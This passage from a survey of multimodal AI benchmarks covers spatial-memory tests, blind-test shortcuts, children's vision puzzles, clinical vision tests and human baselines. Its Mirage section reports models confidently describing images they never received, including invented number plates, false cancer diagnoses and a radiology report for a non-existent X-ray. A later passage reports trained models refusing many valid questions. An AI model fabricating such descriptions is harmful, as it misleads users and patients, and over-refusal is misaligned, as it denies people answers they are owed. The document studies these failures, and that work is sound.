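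Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall and 10.9% on counting with one-hour videos. Its counts stayed small no matter how many objects the video showed. Two-hour videos exceeded its input limit. Despite its lead on VSI-Bench, Cambrian-S-7B scored 38.3% on recall with 10-minute videos, 6.0% with one-hour videos and zero on anything longer.

The team then added a module that predicts the next frame and treats a large prediction error as "surprise". For the recall part of the test, the system compresses unsurprising frames, keeps a memory of fixed size and searches it when the question arrives. For counting, it treats a surprising frame as the start of a new room, counts the objects in each room separately and adds up the results. Both versions did better than the plain model and maintained their performance as the videos got longer.

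### Solving it without spatial memory

Within weeks, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, showed that the recall part needed very little of this. Their program, NoSense, uses only SigLIP, the image-and-caption matcher from the Winoground results:

1. It takes one frame per second and scores how well each matches the name of the hidden object.
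2. It keeps the four best frames, in order.
3. It scores how well each of those frames matches each of the four places.
4. It picks the answer option whose order gives the highest total.

The table shows recall accuracy in per cent, with Cambrian-S using its surprise-based memory.

| System | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| NoSense | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
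| NoSense, given the whole question instead of the object's name | 90.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 |

NoSense still scored about 95% on four-hour videos. It has no language model, does not track objects and keeps only four frames. Those frames contain all the evidence needed to answer the question, and an object that doesn't belong in the room is easy to find.

For the counting part, Udandarao and colleagues joined each 10-minute video to copies of itself, which leaves the number of different chairs, and so the correct answer, unchanged. Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two extra copies and to 0% with five. The system treated every return to a room as a new room and counted its contents again. Length did not cause the drop, because the score held up on ordinary videos of the same length.

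The scoring rule exaggerates the fall to zero. If a video shows 20 chairs and the system counts each of them twice, its answer of 40 is off by 100% and scores 0, the same as an answer of 400. The counts are better evidence than the scores. They rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, as expected if the system cannot recognize places it has already seen. The experiment covered only Cambrian-S, so it doesn't show that other models would fail in the same way.

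### The designers' answer

The critique includes a reply from the Cambrian-S team, dated 20 November 2025. They called the experiments sound and accepted the result on counting. They had deliberately left repeated rooms out of the test because these would make a general solution much harder to find, but said the next version should probably include them.

They disagreed about recall, which they compared to the "needle in a haystack" tests for language models. Those tests hide a random phrase in a long document. A text search would find the phrase at once, but they argued that such a test can still show whether a language model can handle long documents. They also objected that NoSense has the question while it processes the video. They said a system should not, but admitted that their paper had not made this clear.

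That rule would not stop a program like NoSense. Four hours at one frame per second is only 14,400 frames, so the program could store a numerical summary of each and search them after receiving the question. The test would also need a limit on memory, or a requirement to use a general-purpose model. Even then, a high score would show that the model can find four odd frames in a long recording, but not that it represents the layout of the rooms. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't find the teddy bear is unlikely to be keeping track of the house.

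Researchers still use VSI-SUPER. *HIMMEL* (2026), which proposes a way to encode motion in long videos, reports 52.0% on recall and 20.2% on counting. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) also reports results on both parts.

*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the joined clips with unedited recordings from eight kinds of place, including shops, streets and stations. The test has 6,980 questions, and the longest recording runs for more than four hours. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4%. Several models were much better at ordering objects by their first appearance than by their last. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.2% on first appearances and 30.5% on last appearances, which suggests that it did not update its record when an object appeared again.

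The counting scores in the two tests are not comparable, although both papers call the measure mean relative accuracy. Gu and colleagues subtract the relative error from 1, so an answer of 7 when the correct count is 8 scores 0.875, compared with 0.8 under the VSI-Bench formula.

### Where general video tests stand

Video-MME, a widely used test of general video understanding, leaves less room for improvement than the spatial tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.5% on it in 2025. Video-MME's "spatial reasoning" category includes a question that has little to do with the layout of a scene. It is about gravity and is based on a film about the Moon crashing into the Earth.

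When Yang and colleagues gave an image model written captions of 32 frames instead of the frames, it scored more than 20 points above chance on Video-MME, and using the frames gave little or no advantage over the captions. A written summary is therefore often enough to answer the questions, although this result doesn't show that they can be answered without any information from the video. GPT-4o did answer 46.6% correctly with no video at all, a problem the next section covers for newer models.

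*Video-MME-v2* (2026) describes existing video benchmarks as increasingly saturated and introduces a replacement with 3,200 questions on 800 videos. It leaves out questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone and raises the number of options to eight. Questions come in groups of four. In some groups, all four test the same skill, and the score is the square of the share answered correctly, so two right answers out of four earn 0.25 instead of 0.5. In others, the questions follow the steps of an argument, and answers after the first mistake don't count.

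Gemini 3 Pro had the highest group score of any model, 49.4, compared with 90.7 for people. Part of that gap comes from the group scoring, since the model answered 66.1% of individual questions correctly and people answered 94.9%. Without the soundtrack, the model's group score fell to 38.2.

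## The Mirage study, which took the images away (2026)

GPT-4o could answer almost half of Video-MME's questions with no video. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for the same weakness by leaving out the images without telling the models. The models usually answered as if they could see the pictures, and were often right. The paper defines a mirage as an answer that describes the contents of a missing image with no sign of doubt. It distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to something real, such as an extra object in a photograph it received.

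### Describing pictures that nobody sent

The team wrote Phantom-0 to measure how often this happens. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image, but the model receives only the text. GPT-5, the AI judge, checks whether the reply mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that do neither.

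All the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. For most, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Hetzscholdt reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that o3, an older OpenAI model, had answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time in OpenAI's own tests.

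The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and each gave features that matched its answer.

The models detected the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than in their developer interfaces. Adding a line that said there was one attachment brought the mirages back.

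The rates depend on the judge, which can mistake other replies for mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with people's. The smaller model caught 96% of the mirages, but fewer than half of the replies it flagged were mirages. Their test also included wrong images, which a model might describe accurately, so the judge's error rate on Phantom-0 may well be lower.

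### When a medical image fails to arrive

A model can receive a question without its image if an upload fails or a program drops the image. Asadi and colleagues tested this situation by asking Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times, with a line stating that one image was attached.

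"Normal" was among the model's most common diagnoses, and sometimes it gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease. These diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a false cancer diagnosis.

A model can also give false reassurance. In reply to one Phantom-0 question, GPT-5 wrote a radiology report in the standard format and concluded that the non-existent X-ray showed no acute abnormality. A doctor or another program that received only the report couldn't tell from it that the image was missing. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, where other checks might catch the error.

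### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The others were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examination questions). They defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

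GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly without the images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 0.479 / 0.760 = 0.63. On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These ratios include lucky guesses. The team used the version of MMMU-Pro with four options, where random guessing would score 25%. Even if the questions gave nothing away, GPT-5.1's mirage score would be about 0.25 / 0.76 = 0.33. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives

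(0.479 − 0.25) / (0.760 − 0.25) = 0.45

so GPT-5.1 kept a little under half of its above-chance performance. The effect of chance is larger on VQA-RAD, whose questions have yes/no answers. A model that scored 80% there with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.63.

The table shows the same correction applied to the three benchmarks for which the paper gives exact counts, assuming five options per question for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

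| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
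| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

All three models did much better than chance on MMMU-Pro without the images, although the benchmark's makers had removed the questions that text-only models could answer in 2024. That filter had therefore lost some of its effect by 2026.

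Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. One of the paper's main claims is that accuracy without images was always greater than the extra accuracy the images added. This would put every mirage score above 0.5, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the table are lower. The counts may come from a different run than the headline results.

### Leaving the image out or asking for a guess

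Researchers often run a blind test by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy when asked to guess was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. If the two prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

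The team suggests that the model reasons cautiously from the question when asked to guess, but also draws on less obvious patterns in the benchmark when it assumes there is an image. In a separate check, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about these tests in training.

The comparison covers only one model, and the prompt to guess also required a written reason, which may have affected the answers. Even so, a benchmark designer who relies on explicitly asking a model to guess could underestimate how many questions it can answer without the images.

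### A text-only model against radiologists

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Mirage trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions and answers without the X-rays. On the private test set, this "super-guesser" beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than the radiologists on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that described X-rays it had never received.

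The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. It must have learned patterns that the training and test questions share, much like the blind model that Brown and colleagues trained on part of VSI-Bench.

The result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, but weaker evidence about the other models, which had not necessarily trained on these patterns. Neither had the radiologists. The question-only model in the original VQA study had the same advantage when it outscored people who guessed without seeing the picture.

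### B-Clean and the questions it removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean an existing benchmark, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run the models with the images on the remaining questions.

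They applied it to three models without the optional step, which left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The table shows percentage accuracy with the images, before and after cleaning.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
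| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. After cleaning, they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to show which is better.

The models may have answered many of the removed questions correctly by luck. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³ = 0.58. B-Clean would therefore remove about 58% of such questions even if all three models were only guessing, compared with the 75% it removed from MMMU-Pro. With ten guessing models, it would remove about 94%.

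The real models tended to get the same questions right, so they removed a smaller share than independent guesses would have. With their accuracies on MMMU-Pro, independent successes would have removed 1 − 0.521 × 0.504 × 0.554 = 0.85 of the questions. One reason for the overlap could be that some answers can be worked out from the text alone. As a rough illustration, if all three models could work out the same 30% of answers (their average accuracy corrected for chance) and guessed independently on the rest, they would remove 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.58 = 0.71 of the questions, and more than half of those would be lucky guesses.

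Models may also prefer the same plausible option. This matters more than random guessing, which only makes the test smaller, because it changes what kind of question remains. B-Clean removes questions whose most plausible option is correct, so the cleaned test contains an unusually large share of questions whose most plausible option is wrong. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero on it.

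This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to remain after the cleaning, as in Humanity's Last Exam. The drop in a model's score therefore doesn't show how much of the original score came from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the new scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

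### Flawed tests or educated guesses

Asadi and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from inference based on text. Another reading is that some success without the image is to be expected, because people also make educated guesses in examinations. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with 2,548 Vietnamese questions from school-leaving examinations, driving tests and IQ tests. Human reviewers, helped by o3, judged that 93% of the questions required the image.

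Five closed models still averaged 51.5% without the images, compared with 72.7% with them and 25.9% by chance. This gives a mirage score of 0.71, or 0.55 after correcting for chance, similar to the results in the Mirage study.

Dang and colleagues then sorted two models' blind answers by the reasoning the models gave. Gemini 3 Pro relied on subject knowledge or ruled out options in 78% of its answers, and 68% of those were correct. It guessed at random in 5%. In 10%, or 253 answers, it claimed to remember the question, but only 54% of these were correct. The team could match only 56 of the remembered questions to the original examination. Removing them changed the models' average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

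This makes educated guessing a plausible explanation for most of the blind score but doesn't rule out contamination. A model may have memorised an answer, and its stated reasoning may not be how it reached that answer.

Both readings can be true. A doctor who reads a patient's history can often narrow down the diagnosis before looking at the scan, so a medical question isn't faulty just because its text helps. But the score then combines medical knowledge with image reading, and the benchmark's makers shouldn't present it as a measure of image reading alone. Testing people without the images, as the VQA team did, would show how often ordinary guessing succeeds.

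Educated guessing also doesn't excuse describing an image the model never received. Phantom-0 is better evidence of this failure than the benchmark runs, because the prompts for most of the benchmarks told the model to choose exactly one option, which left it little room to object that the image was missing.

VMMU also shows that the choice of filter affects the results. Dang and colleagues removed only the 497 questions that all five models answered correctly without the image, whereas B-Clean removes a question if even one model does. Average accuracy on the original test fell only from 66.8% to 62.8%, and the models' ranking did not change.

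A more direct test of whether models use the image is to compare their answers with and without it. About 42% of the five models' wrong answers with the image matched their answers without it. Some of these matches are coincidences, since a model that picked one of three wrong options at random would match up to a third of the time. The rest suggest that models sometimes keep the answer they would guess without the image, even when they have it.

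### One image out of several

Some benchmarks require a model to combine several images, such as two scans taken months apart. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked 32,688 items from 19 such benchmarks. They first removed items that four open models could all answer from a single image, however the answer options were rotated. Lucky guesses are therefore much less likely to get an item removed than in B-Clean. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then examined each remaining item, and a person settled their disagreements.

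The audit found that a single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. With ambiguous questions, wrong answers and duplicates included, 32.8% of the items as written did not test reasoning across images. The shares varied widely, and in MaRVL, where the model checks a statement against a pair of images, one image or the question alone was enough to answer 56% of the items.

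Cho and colleagues tested the audit on 23 other models by replacing some or all of the images with plain grey ones. They calculated a recovery ratio:

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

If a model scores 40% with no images, 55% with one and 60% with all of them, the ratio is 15 / 20 = 0.75. Unlike the mirage score, this ratio subtracts what the model scores with text alone, including lucky guesses. The median ratio was 0.78 on items that the audit had removed and 0.18 on items that it had kept, so the audit largely separated the two kinds.

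Models also relied on single images when questions required several. On the items the audit had kept, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one of the images. Wrong options picked at random would have matched 46–53% of the time.

The resulting benchmark, ASTERISM, has about 18,700 items, including about 2,000 that the team corrected or rewrote. On a set of 400 hard items, the best closed model scored 68%.

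### Answers from the image alone

A model can also use the image and ignore the question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested 23 benchmarks for this by replacing each question with one from another item and keeping the image and answer options. In one example, the image shows two creatures and the options are types of relationship, such as parasitic and symbiotic. The model still picked the right relationship when the replacement question asked where a giraffe was.

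On the Chinese version of MMBench, a combination of three open models scored 80% with the right question and 70% with an unrelated one. With both the image and the question swapped, it scored 28%. Many of the wrong options apparently did not fit the image, so the models could find the right one without knowing the question. Swapping only the image reduced the score to 34%, so a conventional blind test would have found little wrong with MMBench.

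Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in several other benchmarks designed to make models look at the image, including MMMU-Pro. They conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image-only ones. The evidence comes mostly from comparing different benchmarks, so it doesn't show that removing the text shortcuts created the image-only ones.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks appeared to need both the image and the question overall. Two of these, POPE and MME, pair each image with yes/no questions and balance the answers. As in VQA v2, a model that ignores either one can do little better than chance.

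### Explaining the behaviour and training it away

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving the reference answer a high probability. If *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *H* is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a question has a yes/no answer that the image settles completely. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, using the image gains 1 bit. If the question already makes "yes" 90% likely, using the image gains only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from learning to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to point them out.

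The team therefore trained models on each question with four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The models were trained to answer only when shown the correct image and to decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions about real images still left the rate at 77%.

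The trained models also declined more questions they should have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these refusals rose from 3% to an average of 15% over four runs, and another model refused 44% of valid questions in one run. Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained difficult, and Qwen's mirage rate was 24% on these, compared with close to zero on blank images.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the text alone, and in others it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Cleaning up the wording of questions could help only with the first. The team trained simple classifiers to detect mirage-like answers from two models' internal activity. On closely matched pairs, the classifiers were right 57–75% of the time in one set of tests, where chance would give 50%.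 This shows that the activity carries some information about mirages, but the team presents the two causes as a hypothesis.

Another option is to check the image before releasing an answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on questions with correct, wrong and blank images. They report mirage rates of 57–75% as a share of all questions. A quarter of the questions had the correct image, so the models answered 76–100% of those with a wrong or blank image. A separate detector that compares the image with the question reduced this to 8–10%.

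Models can often tell that an image is inadequate when asked. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used real photographs that lacked the evidence needed to answer. Three closed models declined only 16% of these questions on their own, but recognised 95% as unanswerable when asked whether they could be answered. When asked, they also wrongly rejected 32% of the questions that did have an answer. Training a small model to decide whether to answer before writing its reply raised its share of correct decisions from 57% to 86%.

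## Tests that people find easy (2024–2026)

On expert examinations, a model can often make up for poor vision with knowledge, as the Mirage study's blind runs showed. Other tests make this harder by using visual tasks that need little knowledge and that most adults find easy.

### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took the task types in *BabyVision* from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures and searched the internet for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and the team accepted a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 types. About a third are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short written answer.

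In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to identify which bin each line reaches. In others, it has to find the piece that fills a gap in a pattern, find the shadow that matches a figure, or count the blocks in a stack.

The table shows accuracy in per cent at the test's launch in January 2026.

| Type of task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
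|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine visual differences | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Visual patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
| All | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

If every multiple-choice question has four options, guessing on those alone would earn about 9% of the marks (0.348 × 0.25), so Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly better than chance. No model got more than 22% of the questions on counting stacked blocks right, while the adults got all of them right.

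Chen and colleagues suggest that models turn a picture into something like a verbal description before they reason about it, and lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a line. One of their experiments fits this explanation. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles, its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines fell slightly. The team thinks this kind of training mainly improves written reasoning, which helps little with tracing a curve.

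Another experiment suggests that putting the picture into words is not the whole problem. The team had image generators draw the solutions to 280 of the puzzles, which should reduce the need for words. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes, although Gemini 3 Pro had solved 30% of the mazes by answering in words. The comparison is loose because the models and the marking differed.

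The paper also compares models with children, who took a 20-question version of the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points (four questions) below the six-year-olds but above the three-year-olds. The tasks are evidently not effortless for three-year-olds, although the abstract says they are, since a model that fails half the questions can outscore them.

### Clinical tests of vision

Neuropsychologists use simple visual tasks to find out which abilities a patient has lost, for instance after a stroke. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 existing tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. The tests came from clinical batteries (29) and a collection based on classic psychology experiments (22). The tasks include comparing the lengths of two lines, naming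 letters that overlap, and recognising an object from its cut-up pieces.

Clinicians judge a patient's score by how far it falls from the average of healthy adults:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the patient's score, *μ* is the average score of healthy people and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much their scores vary. A *z* below −2 counts as a clinically significant deficit.

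Suppose healthy adults average 95% on a line-length test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that scores 87% has a *z* of −2.7, which counts as a deficit. If adults average 80% on a naming test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 70% has a *z* of −1 and counts as normal, although it is 10 points below the average instead of 8. The rule is therefore strictest on tests that nearly everyone finds easy.

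GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deficits on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. (One test had no published standard deviation.) If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy adult would score below the deficit cutoff on about one test in 50 by chance. The models exceeded the human average by two standard deviations on only one or two tests each, but this can be impossible on an easy test, as in the line-length example, where it would take a score above 101%.

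The models had trouble with tasks that seem simplest to people, such as comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles. They named ordinary letters and shapes as well as people did, but did much worse when the letters and shapes overlapped. They were slightly better than people, on average, at recognising whole objects.

That pattern may also arise because the models are better at naming than at comparing, since most of the object tests asked for a name and most of the simpler ones asked for a comparison. Some tests also have only five items, so one mistake lowers the score by 20 points. The models date from 2024, so the list of deficits may be out of date.

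### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer what a scene implies but doesn't show. The companies Scale AI and Elorian released the benchmark in October 2026. It has 522 open-ended questions about 288 images and 234 videos, covering physical layout, cause and effect, social situations, and patterns or rules.

One question is whether two more law journals of the same size would fit on a library shelf. They would, if someone pushed the leaning books upright. Another is whether the letter T in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. It would not, because the stop sign isn't directly below it. A third is why a man in green isn't crossing an empty stretch of road. He has stopped to photograph a marching band.

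Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of reviewers accepted 522 of them. The reviewers rejected questions that needed special knowledge, that could be answered from a close-up of the picture, or that they disagreed on. Each accepted question has a reference answer and a rubric, and a model must meet every criterion in the rubric to pass. About 72% of the rubrics have only one criterion. Claude Opus 5 judges the answers and sees the reference answer but not the picture. When two other models re-marked five models' answers, the ranking stayed the same and no score differed by more than four points between judges.

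The table gives the share of questions passed, in per cent.

| Who answered | All | Images | Videos | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no image or video | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

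By late October, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra was less than two points, and each score had a margin of error of about four points.

The blind score of 6.6% may be too low. The prompt for that run told the model not to guess and to say so if it lacked information, whereas the Mirage study got its high blind scores by leaving the image out without comment. Some questions also have only two plausible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The blind model passed some of these by luck, although Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) states that a model can't pass by guessing. The blind model got 67 questions right at least once in three attempts, but only four every time.

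An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that looking harder can reveal answers, although they also claim that it won't. They gave four models tools to crop, enlarge and measure pictures, and tested them in this harness on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. The two Claude models also wrote at least 12 times as much reasoning in the harness, so closer looking may not explain the whole gain. But the biggest improvements came on questions whose evidence was visible in the picture.

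Tools did not help with judging depth. One question was where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a bald man, if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered three times that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it enlarged the picture, drew a vertical line down from the bulb and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. The line showed where the bulb and the head overlap in the flat picture, but not how far apart they are in depth.

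### What the human score depends on

A claim that models fall far short of people is only as reliable as the human baseline, which depends on how many people took the test, their skills, the time and tools they had, and their reasons to try hard. VisReason, a visual benchmark introduced in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), is a useful contrast to the three tests above. The table shows what each team reports.

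| Baseline | Who took part | Time | Tools | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, children | 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, from one school | 45 minutes | Not stated | Volunteers |
| BabyVision, adults | 16 with at least a bachelor's degree | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clinical study, online group | 60 adults in the UK and US | Self-paced, two sessions of about 50 minutes | Not stated | £9 an hour |
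| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 20 annotators | Not stated | Not stated | Contractor's standard rates |
| VisReason | 10 graduate students | Not stated | None | Volunteers |

VisReason gave its volunteers questions from the areas they were best at, so one person taking the whole test would probably score below the group's average. The BabyVision adults each answered all 388 questions, so their score of 94.1% reflects individual performance, though only that of graduates.

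The Sixth Sense figures imply one human answer per question. People were right on 94.1% of the 459 questions they felt sure about and 85.7% of the other 63, which makes 486 right answers out of 522, or 93.1%. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about two points either way. It is probably somewhat larger, because only 20 people gave all the answers, so one careless person could affect about 26 of them. Even so, it is small compared with a gap of almost 38 points.

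Combining several people's answers, as in Visual Commonsense Reasoning, can raise the human baseline. If each of five people is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. Comparing that figure with a single answer from a model would exaggerate the gap between people and the model.

Guo and colleagues define intuition as fast and automatic, but they report no time limit or response times for the annotators. The annotators' score of 93.1% therefore shows that people can answer the questions, but not that they can do so quickly. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators had helped to write or review questions, which would have given them practice at the kind of answer the rubrics reward.

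People and models should also receive the same information. Most models tested in Sixth Sense received no more than 500 frames of each video, about one every three seconds for the longest clip. When Guo and colleagues cut the limit to ten frames, GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos fell from 51.7% to 33.8%. Missing frames may therefore explain some of the gap between people and models on long videos, but the gap is about as large on still images.

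An hourly rate pays people the same whether or not they answer correctly. The clinical study excluded three people from each session for failing attention checks, and five more from the second session for not following instructions. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do, but it raises the average score. The BabyVision children took the test in a single class period, and a bored three-year-old can score as badly as one who can't see the answer.

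### Choosing questions that models fail

A benchmark's makers can also widen the gap by how they choose questions. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions. Model A always gets 400 right, always gets 400 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 200, so its true accuracy is 50%. The team runs A once and keeps only the questions it got wrong, which are the 400 it always fails and about 100 on which it was unlucky. If the team runs A again on these roughly 500 questions, A gets about 50 right.

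| Who answers | All 1,000 questions | The 500 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B, with unrelated strengths | 50% | 50% |
| People, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 90% |

The gap between people and model A has doubled from 40 points to 80, although the ability of either has not changed. Model B now appears far better than A, though the two are equally accurate on the full set. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so B would usually score between 10% and 50%.

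Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter with several models at once. In the September 2026 version of its successor, HLE-Rolling, Phan and colleagues also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which would lower an unchanged model's score.

None of the three tests in this section appears to have used such a filter. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe in detail how they selected questions, and neither mentions removing those that a model had answered correctly. In the remaining study, the clinical tests are older than the models, and the other tests follow established experiments. The low scores on all three are therefore better evidence of weakness than the launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

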